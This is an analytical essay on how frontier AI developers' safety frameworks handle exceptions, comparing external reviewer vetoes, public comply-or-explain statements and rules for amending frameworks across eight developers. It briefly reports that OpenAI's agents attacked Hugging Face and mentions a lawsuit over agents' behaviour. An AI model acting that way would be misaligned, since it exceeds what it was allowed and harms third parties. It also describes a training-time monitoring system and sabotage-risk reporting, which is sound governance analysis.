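On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a one-page accord. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so it gives the auditor no power to block anything. A company could satisfy it with the least demanding compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, though it had promised embedded evaluators before signing.

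Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, and that California and New York require no audit. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be given access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

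These audits still happen after the fact. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so an auditor who finds a breach can report it but can't stop a release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", so a generous exception in a framework could pass an Illinois audit too. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so no company has had to commission an audit yet.

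New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU center. Virginia has told officials to study independent verification. In Congress, a draft of the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

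### What a sign-off clause has to settle

A promise to "seek independent approval" would leave the company almost as free as before. The drafter has to answer eight questions:

- Which decisions need approval, and who determines that one of them has come up?
- Who is the reviewer, and who steps in if the reviewer has a conflict of interest?
- Who appoints and pays the reviewer, and on what grounds can they dismiss the reviewer?
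- Which people, records and systems may the reviewer see?
- What does the company have to show to get approval?
- How long does the reviewer have, and when does the clock start?
- If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, is the exception approved or refused?
- What may the reviewer publish, and who can remove parts of it?

The question about silence is easy to miss and can decide everything. If silence means approval, a company can send a thousand pages on a Friday and wait for the deadline to pass. If silence means refusal, the company has a reason to send a short, clear request and to make sure that the reviewer has enough staff. "Leadership may approve exceptions" could become:

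> The company must get the reviewer's written agreement before letting anyone outside the testing team use a model without a safeguard that Annex A requires. The reviewer will agree only if the company shows that the exception would not make a mass-casualty attack more likely. The reviewer may see any record and question any employee it considers relevant. It will decide within ten working days of receiving the request, or within 48 hours if the company shows that waiting would endanger lives. If the reviewer does not respond in time, the request is refused. The reviewer may publish its decision and reasons, leaving out only details that would help someone make a weapon or steal the model. A panel with no financial interest in the company appoints the reviewer and a substitute, who acts when the reviewer has a conflict of interest, each for a single three-year term. The company pays a fee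 fixed at the start and may not dismiss the reviewer because of a decision.

The details are invented, but each one closes a gap in an existing arrangement. Review is required whenever someone is about to use the model without a safeguard, so the company can't avoid it by giving the decision another name. The reviewer can't win a second term by being agreeable. Leadership can still refuse to use an exception the reviewer has approved, but going ahead without approval breaches the framework, which it could not have done under the original sentence.

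Suppose a new virus is spreading, and a vaccine maker asks an AI company for access to its model without the filter that keeps blocking questions about the virus. The AI company could offer to check each scientist's identity and record every session. The reviewer might well agree within 48 hours that lifting the filter on these terms wouldn't make an attack more likely.

A request based on competition would be harder to judge. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model without a filter, the company could argue that removing its own filter adds no risk. The redraft allows this argument but requires the company to prove it to an outsider. If a drafter thinks this reasoning would let every developer follow the least careful one, they could add that the company "may not rely on what other developers' models already make possible". This wording would be much stricter than OpenAI's marginal-risk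 clause or Anthropic's rule.

### Whether outside approval would work

Anthropic argued in early 2026 that broader external review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Since then, METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Skilled people may be harder to find than funding. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If all eight developers had teams as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 48 specialists, each working with only one developer. Reviewing only exceptions would take far fewer people if exceptions are rare.

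Even good reviewers may not be able to answer the question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Under the redraft, this uncertainty counts against the exception, because the company has to prove its case. Some harmless exceptions would fail for lack of evidence, but that seems acceptable when the company can still use the model with its safeguards on.

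The more serious objection is that companies may capture their auditors, and not only through fees. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients and may go easy on them, especially when they also sell those clients other services. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

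That dependence can influence what evaluators write. After METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. A fixed term and a written right of access would reduce this pressure, because the company couldn't shut a reviewer out after an unwelcome decision. The company would still have an interest in who gets appointed. Anthropic's trust now approves the company's reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to management, though the trust is part of Anthropic's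 structure.

Companies also have good reason to worry about their secrets leaking. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive banking data held by Capital One. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed its public infrastructure in the other, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises and devices, as OpenAI did in its pilot. A reviewer of exceptions also needs to know less than an embedded evaluator. To judge the vaccine maker's request, the reviewer would need the test results, the proposed safeguards and the customer's identity, but probably not the details of how the company trained the model.

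A reviewer that can veto an exception has less need to publish its reasons, because it can affect the outcome without public pressure. METR, by contrast, influences Anthropic mainly through what it can tell the public, so every redaction weakens its influence. A company that thinks the redraft's publication rule requires too much disclosure could therefore ask for more secrecy in return for accepting the veto, but the public would then find it harder to notice if the reviewer had been captured.

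Outside review also takes time. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Ten working days could be too short if a company is slow to hand over records, but could also feel very long to a company in a close race. The clause delays only the exception, though, so the company can still release the model on schedule with the required safeguards. The delay hurts a company most when those safeguards aren't ready, which is also when an exception is most dangerous.

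A veto may also make people in the company feel less responsible. Staff may check a risky plan less carefully if they expect a reviewer to catch mistakes, and leadership can point to the approval if something goes wrong. Anthropic insists that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. A framework could help keep the company accountable by requiring a named executive to sign each request and by stating that approval is no defence if the company withheld information. Homewood and colleagues note that responsibility also becomes less clear when several firms share a review, which is a reason to have one reviewer make the final decision even if others contribute expertise.

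One could also fairly question why a private body should decide how much risk the public bears. Americans for Responsible Innovation would never let private firms judge whether a framework is good enough, and deciding on an exception is that kind of judgment. A government body would have more legitimacy. But until one has the power and staff to do the job, either a private outsider or the company's own leadership must decide most exceptions, and the leadership has more to gain from approving them.

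### Adoption by developer

None of the eight developers appears to give an outsider a veto over exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest checks on their leadership, but those checks are part of each company's own structure. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 rest mainly on their 2025 texts.

| Developer | Text and date | Check within the company | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
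| Anthropic | Version 3.0, 24 February 2026, with changes in version 3.2, 29 April; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July | Board and trust must approve reports that rely on marginal risk | Yearly procedural review; review of some redacted reports; separate agreement with METR |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Board can reverse leadership's decisions | Audits of security controls; "may solicit" advice; has pledged embedded evaluators |
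| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement | Google joined METR's 2026 pilot risk assessment and signed the accord |
| Meta | Text scored in the 2025 study | Probably none independent of senior leaders | Joined METR's pilot and signed the accord |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | No clear decision-maker | Signed the accord |
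| Microsoft | Text scored in the 2025 study | Senior executives own the risks | Probably advice only |
| Amazon | Text scored in the 2025 study | Named senior posts receive results above a threshold | Probably advice only |
| G42 | Text scored in the 2025 study | A governance board receives regular test reports | Yearly external audit |

Anthropic would have to change its policy the least to adopt external sign-off. Its trust already has a say in marginal-risk decisions and the choice of reviewers, so the policy would mainly need a sentence requiring the chosen reviewer to agree before the company proceeds.

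## Public justification when a rule is set aside

A company that won't accept an outside veto might still agree to explain its exceptions in public. In company law, this is called "comply or explain". It dates from 1992, when a British committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury wrote a code of good practice for listed companies. A company could depart from the code, for example by appointing too few outside directors, as long as it told shareholders and explained why.

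Under a comply-or-explain rule, a chief executive who wants to lift a filter for a large customer only has to publish a statement explaining why, whatever readers think of it, whereas a veto would require someone else's agreement. The rule can still prevent some bad decisions, because executives may drop a plan that they would be embarrassed to defend in writing. It also leaves a record that a regulator or a later chief executive can check against what happened.

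Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation for setting aside a rule can sell their shares or vote against the directors. The people who might die in a biological attack have no such vote, so an AI company has to persuade regulators, staff, customers and journalists, who may not read its explanations.

### What an explanation has to contain

A company can explain a decision without telling anyone anything. Suppose a rival has released a dangerous model with no filter, and the company decides to relax its own. It could publish this:

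> After careful consideration of the evolving landscape, we have adjusted our safeguards to a level we consider appropriate.

Or it could publish this, with invented details:

> Until 31 March, 400 verified research customers can use the model without the filter that Annex A requires on questions about growing listed agents. We record every session instead. In our tests, the filter stopped 96% of dangerous requests. Recording doesn't stop any, but it lets us close a suspicious account, usually within a day. Two of the five members of the safety committee voted against this, because a stolen account would give an attacker a day of help. The chief executive approved it on 4 January.

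Readers can argue with the second statement because they know which rule the company has set aside, what the evidence is, what replaces the filter, what risk remains, who objected, who decided and when the exception ends. The objection is probably what the company would least like to publish, and outsiders usually have no other way to learn of it. Without an end date, a single explanation could cover an exception that lasts for years.

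A useful public explanation for setting aside a rule gives both the risk the company adds and the total risk. Suppose the models already on the market create a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and one more unfiltered model would raise it to 2.1%. The company releasing that model could truthfully report that it adds very little risk. But if ten developers reasoned this way and each added 0.1 percentage points, the chance would reach 3%.

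"Leadership may approve exceptions" could become:

> Leadership may approve an exception only in a signed statement that the company publishes ten working days before the exception takes effect. The statement will identify the requirement, the evidence for and against setting it aside, the safeguards that replace it, and the remaining risk, in total and compared with models already available. Any member of the safety committee who disagrees may add up to 500 words. The company may remove only details that would help an attacker. The exception ends after 90 days unless leadership publishes a new statement. If waiting would endanger lives, the company may act at once and publish within three days. Making an exception without a statement breaches this framework.

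An external reviewer with a veto could have refused the exception for the 400 customers. Under the public justification clause, leadership can proceed despite two objections but must disclose them. A drafter could also combine the two clauses, requiring the reviewer's sign-off for exceptions to safeguards against mass-casualty attacks and a public explanation for all other exceptions.

### Before or after the decision

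Publishing the justification before acting on the exception gives others a chance to respond. A scientist might point out that the company has misread its test, or a regulator might ask for a delay. Leadership can also change its mind more easily before customers have built products on the unfiltered model. If the exception is to release a model's weights, an explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent anything.

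Publishing a justification for setting a rule aside takes time and may reveal the company's plans to competitors. It may also reveal to attackers when a filter will be removed. An emergency can justify publishing later, provided that the requirement sets a deadline.

Staff can write down the reasons for setting a rule aside before they do so, even if the public sees them only afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration it is still working towards. Writing the reasons first makes it harder to invent them later, but outsiders benefit only if the company eventually publishes the document or lets someone independent read it.

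Anthropic has published explanations after the fact. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. Anthropic gave its reasons and judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, but it didn't report whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

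### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause already contains a limited duty to explain. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it appeared. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself also applies when a rival has developed such a system but not released it. Outsiders can test a released model, but not one that a competitor keeps on its own servers.

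Before it adjusts its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival has created this situation. Outsiders could check part of that if the rival's model is public, though the clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish its evidence. OpenAI also has to assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition is the hardest to check, because OpenAI gives no number for "meaningfully" and makes the assessment itself.

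The duty to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is the easiest condition to check, since it only requires seeing whether a statement exists. But the clause sets no deadline for the statement and doesn't require it to include reasons, objections or an end date.

OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information that confirms it. Outsiders could send the same dangerous requests to both models and count the refusals, but they couldn't easily compare how well the two companies guard their weights. The condition may also require very little. If the rival's filter stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own fall from 95% to 25% and still be more protective.

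This condition would work better if every developer adopted it. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so the less protective one could not use the clause to match its competitor. But a developer without such a clause can keep lowering the level of protection that the others have to beat.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Its public statements in 2026 mostly describe strengthening safeguards or delaying releases. *Path to Astra* calls for stronger safeguards for the company's first model at the Critical level, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

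Rivals' models could still have influenced OpenAI's safeguards without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as part of its ordinary judgment. OpenAI would not have to treat this as an adjustment, so the duty to acknowledge it might never apply. A drafter could prevent this by requiring an announcement whenever another company's model affects the level of safeguards, whichever section staff rely on.

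OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework instead describes documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Any explanation would benefit from including these conditions, because readers could watch for them. But OpenAI does not promise in this passage to publish the document.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic explains its decisions on a schedule as well as when it departs from its plans. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes at least any internal model that does large-scale,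 fully autonomous research. The report doesn't have to cover an unreleased model that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon, even though a thief could steal the model's weights.

A Risk Report has to describe the evidence and safeguards for each model, assess the overall risk, and explain whether and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. In the invented example of ten developers, each company would have to discuss the 3% risk as well as its own 0.1 points. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier AI company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

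Anthropic must explain more if it determines that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It then has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. This duty, like the need for approval by the board and the trust, depends on Anthropic's own judgment, so it would not apply if Anthropic judged the risk to be moderate.

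The policy also applies "comply or explain" directly to safeguards. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. The public might not learn of a deviation until almost seven months after it started, when it could already be over. This could happen if the deviation began the day after a report's cutoff date, that report came out 30 days after the cutoff, and the next one came out six months later.

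Internal critics have more chance to be heard than at most companies, but mainly by their colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive their feedback before deciding, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report. The policy does not commit the company to publishing internal objections, though outside reviewers may publish theirs.

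A report that Anthropic published on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it adopted this system, gives some idea of how such explanations work. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish confidently and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

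This partly explains a hard decision. Readers learned that the finding was close and that Anthropic was not relying on it alone, which a bare statement that the model was below the threshold would have hidden. But Anthropic didn't say in its announcement who made the determination, whether anyone disagreed, or what result would have changed the determination. A candid tone also can't make up for weak evidence, which was METR's complaint about part of the February Risk Report.

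### Google DeepMind, Meta and rules that bend silently

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reasoning is sensible for some safeguards. If one company protects its model weights from foreign intelligence agencies and its competitors don't, the agencies can steal a competitor's weights instead.

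But Google DeepMind attached none of OpenAI's conditions to the warning. It could leave out a safeguard because rivals had done so and never mention it. A public justification would fit this case well, since the company would keep all its freedom and owe only an account of how it used it:

> If the company does not apply a safeguard in this framework because other developers have not adopted it, the company will publish within 30 days which safeguard it did not apply, which developers it compared itself with, and what it is doing instead.

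Anthropic once had a similar provision in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 first version of its policy allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This explanation would have been unusual because its audience had the power to fix the problem.

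A duty to explain is harder to apply to Meta's framework. Its thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so if a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's may not reach the threshold. Meta would then have set no rule aside, so it would have nothing to explain. To cover this case, a drafter would have to require the company to announce when it puts a model below a threshold because of what other models can do.

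### Whether explanation becomes permission

Williams and Freund describe a serious drawback of relying on reports. If Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards while its pause commitment stood, it would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly a response from regulators. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies the release "will not trigger the same reaction". Critics would have no broken promise to point to, because the company would have done what its policy requires. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

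Repeatedly explaining departures from a rule can also weaken the rule. After finishing its tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality. One of the two lessons it drew from all four lapses was that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic may well have been right about the tests, but if a company relaxes a rule after each departure, the rule will soon be so loose that the company never has to justify breaking it.

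Companies have been explaining departures from corporate governance codes for longer, and their explanations have often been inadequate. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance cited a study which found that companies did not sufficiently explain over 60% of their departures from national codes. Some companies said only that they had departed from a recommendation, and others gave general or limited reasons. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations.

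Rising compliance may mean that companies would rather follow a rule than explain why they haven't, though investors were also pressing for better governance in those years. The poor explanations suggest that a bare duty to give reasons produces sentences like the one about the "evolving landscape". In 2014 the Commission responded by recommending that a company describe how it departed from the code, why, how it made the decision, when it expects to comply again if the departure is temporary, and, where applicable, what it does instead. The redraft above includes most of these items.

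AI companies might do worse than the companies in these studies because their exceptions are harder to see from outside. Investors can usually see how many outside directors a board has, so they can easily spot a missing explanation, but nobody outside an AI company can see that it has switched off a filter for one customer. An annual compliance review could look for exceptions that the company never announced, which is one reason to combine such a review with public justification.

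Williams and Freund still prefer Anthropic's openness to keeping the pause commitment and using the footnote to avoid it, which would have given the company a reason to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. This is a good argument for honesty about rules that a company doesn't intend to keep. It is weaker for rules that the company can keep without too much hardship, since a duty to explain makes those easier to abandon too.

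### Dangerous details and lawsuits

An attacker who read the invented statement about 400 research customers would know what kind of account to steal. The company could publish a vaguer version and give the full one to a government body. Much of the work may already be done. Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain broadly the same information companies are expected to provide under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

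A company that may redact details needs limits on what it can redact. Anthropic discloses when it has redacted something and aims to justify each redaction briefly. But its list of grounds for redaction is open-ended and includes protecting intellectual property, which could cover nearly anything about how a model works. The redraft allows a company to redact only what would help an attacker. A company might reasonably want permission to redact personal data and material it cannot legally publish as well.

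Lawyers may object more strongly than security staff, and a cautious lawyer would advise publishing as little as possible. If an attacker used one of the 400 accounts, the company would already have published proof that it removed a safeguard over two internal objections. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A published dissent would be useful evidence for a claim like that. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

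Legislators could bar courts from treating a good-faith explanation as an admission of fault, but this would deprive victims of evidence when a company had been reckless. A framework can improve the incentives without a new law, at least in California. Silence is usually the safer choice today, but SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that had promised to explain its exceptions would take a legal risk by staying silent as well as by explaining.

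### Adoption by developer

Anthropic explains its decisions more fully than the other seven companies, and OpenAI has the clearest duty to announce a specific exception. Neither has promised to publish internal objections or to set an end date for each exception. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 rest on their 2025 texts and are less certain. The xAI entry is also less certain. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August 2026, so its clause on rivals may change.

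| Developer | Text and date | Public explanation it promises | What it can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Reasons for proceeding, every three to six months; noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described | Deviations until a later report; internal objections |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Acknowledgement of any reduction in safeguards under its clause on rivals; reasons for major releases | The influence of rivals' models on ordinary judgments about safeguards |
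| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0, February 2025 (version 3.1 has been in force since 17 April 2026) | A general warning that its safeguards may depend on other developers | Which safeguard it leaves out, and when |
| Meta | Text scored in the 2025 study | Probably none for exceptions | A finding that a model is below a threshold because rivals' models can do the same |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Probably none for exceptions | Probably any exception |
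| Microsoft | Text scored in the 2025 study | Probably none for exceptions | Probably any exception |
| Amazon | Text scored in the 2025 study | Probably none for exceptions | Probably any exception |
| G42 | Text scored in the 2025 study | Probably none for exceptions | Probably any exception that its yearly auditor doesn't report publicly |

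## Notice, review and expiry: rules for changing the text

A developer can avoid having to justify an exception by changing the rule. Suppose a company has registered a threshold of 60% on its 50 laboratory tasks, and its new model solves 33 of them, or 66%. The company could ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception, or publish a signed statement with colleagues' objections attached. It could also edit the framework the same day and raise the threshold to 80%. The 95% interval for 33 tasks out of 50 ends at 77.6%, so the model would then be below the threshold even under the strict rule for unclear results, and the company would comply with its framework without an exception.

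Precise wording doesn't stop a company from rewriting a rule. A company under pressure will either break the rule or rewrite it, whichever is easier, so serious consequences for breaking it protect nobody if rewriting it has none. Precision does make the rewriting easier to see. Anyone who compares the two versions will notice that 60% has become 80%, but they won't see a change in how the company interprets "significantly assist". Readers need the old version to make that comparison, and they need to hear about the change early enough to act on it.

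### Six rules for amendments

Several different rules can slow an amendment down or expose it, and each would affect the company with the 66% model differently.

- A change log is a dated list of what changed between versions, ideally with reasons. The company could still raise the threshold tonight, and readers would find out afterwards.
- A notice period is the time that must pass between announcing an amendment and its taking effect. With 60 days' notice, the threshold would stay at 60% for another two months.
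- A comment period gives outsiders time to object, and usually obliges the company to reply. The company could still go ahead once it had replied.
- A rule for models already in training keeps those models under the old text. The 66% model would remain above its threshold, and the 80% line would apply only to later models.
- A scheduled review obliges the company to reconsider the framework by a set date. The company may decide to change nothing, and no rule lapses if the review is late.
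- A sunset clause ends a rule or permission on a set date unless someone renews it.

A notice period alone is easy to plan around. Developers know months ahead roughly when a model will be ready, so a company could announce a higher threshold 60 days before the launch without delaying it. The rule for models already in training makes this much harder, because the company would have to announce the change before the final training run, when it doesn't yet know how the model will score.

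That rule needs to define when a model counts as new, which isn't obvious when developers keep training a model after release and build the next one from it. If every descendant counted as the same model, the old text could apply for years. A drafter could borrow a measure from METR's example framework and treat a descendant as new once its effective compute has doubled.

### What happens when a rule expires

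A sunset clause can expose the public if it ends a safeguard, or protect the public if it ends an exception to one. Suppose a framework requires a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens but lets verified research customers use the model without it, and both provisions expire on 31 December. If nobody remembers to renew the filter requirement, it no longer applies to any customer from 1 January. If only the exception is forgotten, the filter applies to research customers again.

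American law has examples of both. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It didn't renew the ban in 2004, so the sales became legal again under federal law without a vote to repeal it. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act gave the government new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. If Congress had done nothing, the earlier limits on the government would have returned.

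Congress extended the deadline briefly, then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006. It renewed the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. So expiry dates often lead to renewal, and an exception that leadership must renew every 90 days could easily become permanent in practice. But these deadlines did sometimes force a real decision. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, opponents used an approaching expiry date to get the programme ended.

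A company lacks many of the checks Congress has when a law comes up for renewal, such as an opposition, public votes and two chambers that can disagree. A chief executive can renew an exception in a private meeting, so a sunset clause in a safety framework needs a renewal process that requires more than signing the same form again. For example, the company could have to show new evidence or get the outside reviewer's agreement each time.

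In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies expire unless the legislature reviews and renews them. Most states soon copied it, but several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. A framework in which every rule expired each year could exhaust the safety staff in the same way. It would also give opponents of a safeguard a yearly chance to remove it by letting it lapse. Expiry dates are better suited to exceptions, which should be few.

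An amendment can expire too. A company that believes its filter requirement is too strict could suspend it for six months. The requirement would then return unless the company renewed the suspension, so the company could see how the change works before deciding whether to keep it. Letting the whole framework expire would be much riskier. A large developer covered by California's SB 53 would be left without the framework the law requires, and a company not covered by such a law would have no rules.

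### Revisions without reasons

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had each made some provisions less specific or less firm without a clear justification. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one, and it formally let the company use a small increase in risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment. The researchers did not find that second provision in version 2.0.

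These revisions don't prove that either company became less careful. As the researchers point out, a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document, or discover that an old commitment was badly calibrated. Without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting its commitments or weakening them. Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which came with extensive reasons that critics could dispute without having to guess at the company's motives.

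A promise can also disappear over several versions. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. By the time of SaferAI's study, hardly any company promised to look for unknown risks. A good change log would list each deleted commitment, so readers would not have to compare versions line by line.

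Stelling and colleagues note that unexplained changes are especially hard to interpret close to a high-stakes deployment, and cite a case that the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in 2025. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 that spring is an example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of insiders, such as employees trying to steal the model, that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. On 22 May, Anthropic released Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for it.

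The narrower standard may have been sensible, since it is very hard to protect a model from every employee who works on the systems that run it. But when a company changes a standard eight days before a launch, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or lowered a standard it was about to miss. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice on 14 May, the change would have taken effect on 13 July. The company could then have met the old standard, delayed the release by 52 days or openly made an exception. The public would have learned more about how secure the model was from any of these.

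### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework shows that an announcement tells readers little without a draft of the new text. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and it intended to involve external organisations. It published no draft, gave no date for the new text and announced no comment period.

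The new text doesn't appear to have come out by early December, more than 15 weeks later. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training safety cases. On 18 November it published an explanation of how it manages risk from training to deployment, which describes new processes but doesn't appear to introduce a new version of the Preparedness Framework. So version 2, from April 2025, is apparently still in force.

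OpenAI tightened its practices without waiting for the new text. In August, it described a monitoring system for training and testing its most capable models with tools. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development.

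The 30-minute rule is more exact than much of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI announced it in a blog post and never put it in the framework. OpenAI could therefore drop the rule without amending the framework, so change logs and notice periods can't protect it. A drafter could address this by requiring the company to add any safeguard to the framework within, say, 60 days of publicly relying on it to justify training or releasing a model.

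OpenAI handled the previous revision differently. In April 2025 it published the new text and a summary of the changes on the same day, with reasons for several of them. Critics therefore saw both documents only after the company had made its decisions. AI Lab Watch judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, but underspecified and inadequate, particularly on misaligned models. OpenAI could have used that criticism more easily if it had first published the text as a draft.

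### What the law requires when a text changes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, appears to set the same rules.

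The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail, but mainly for the regulator. Every update must include a version number, a date and a change log explaining how and why the framework has changed. The developer must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to the updated text within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The developer must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that it has not been following the framework.

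Section 7 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines elements of the Californian and European rules. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and several senior officers can propose updates, and OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process. The company presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which doesn't clearly give either board the power to reject them. OpenAI publishes the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days of the update.

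| Rules | Who receives the change, and when | Reasons | Regular review | Public notice before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
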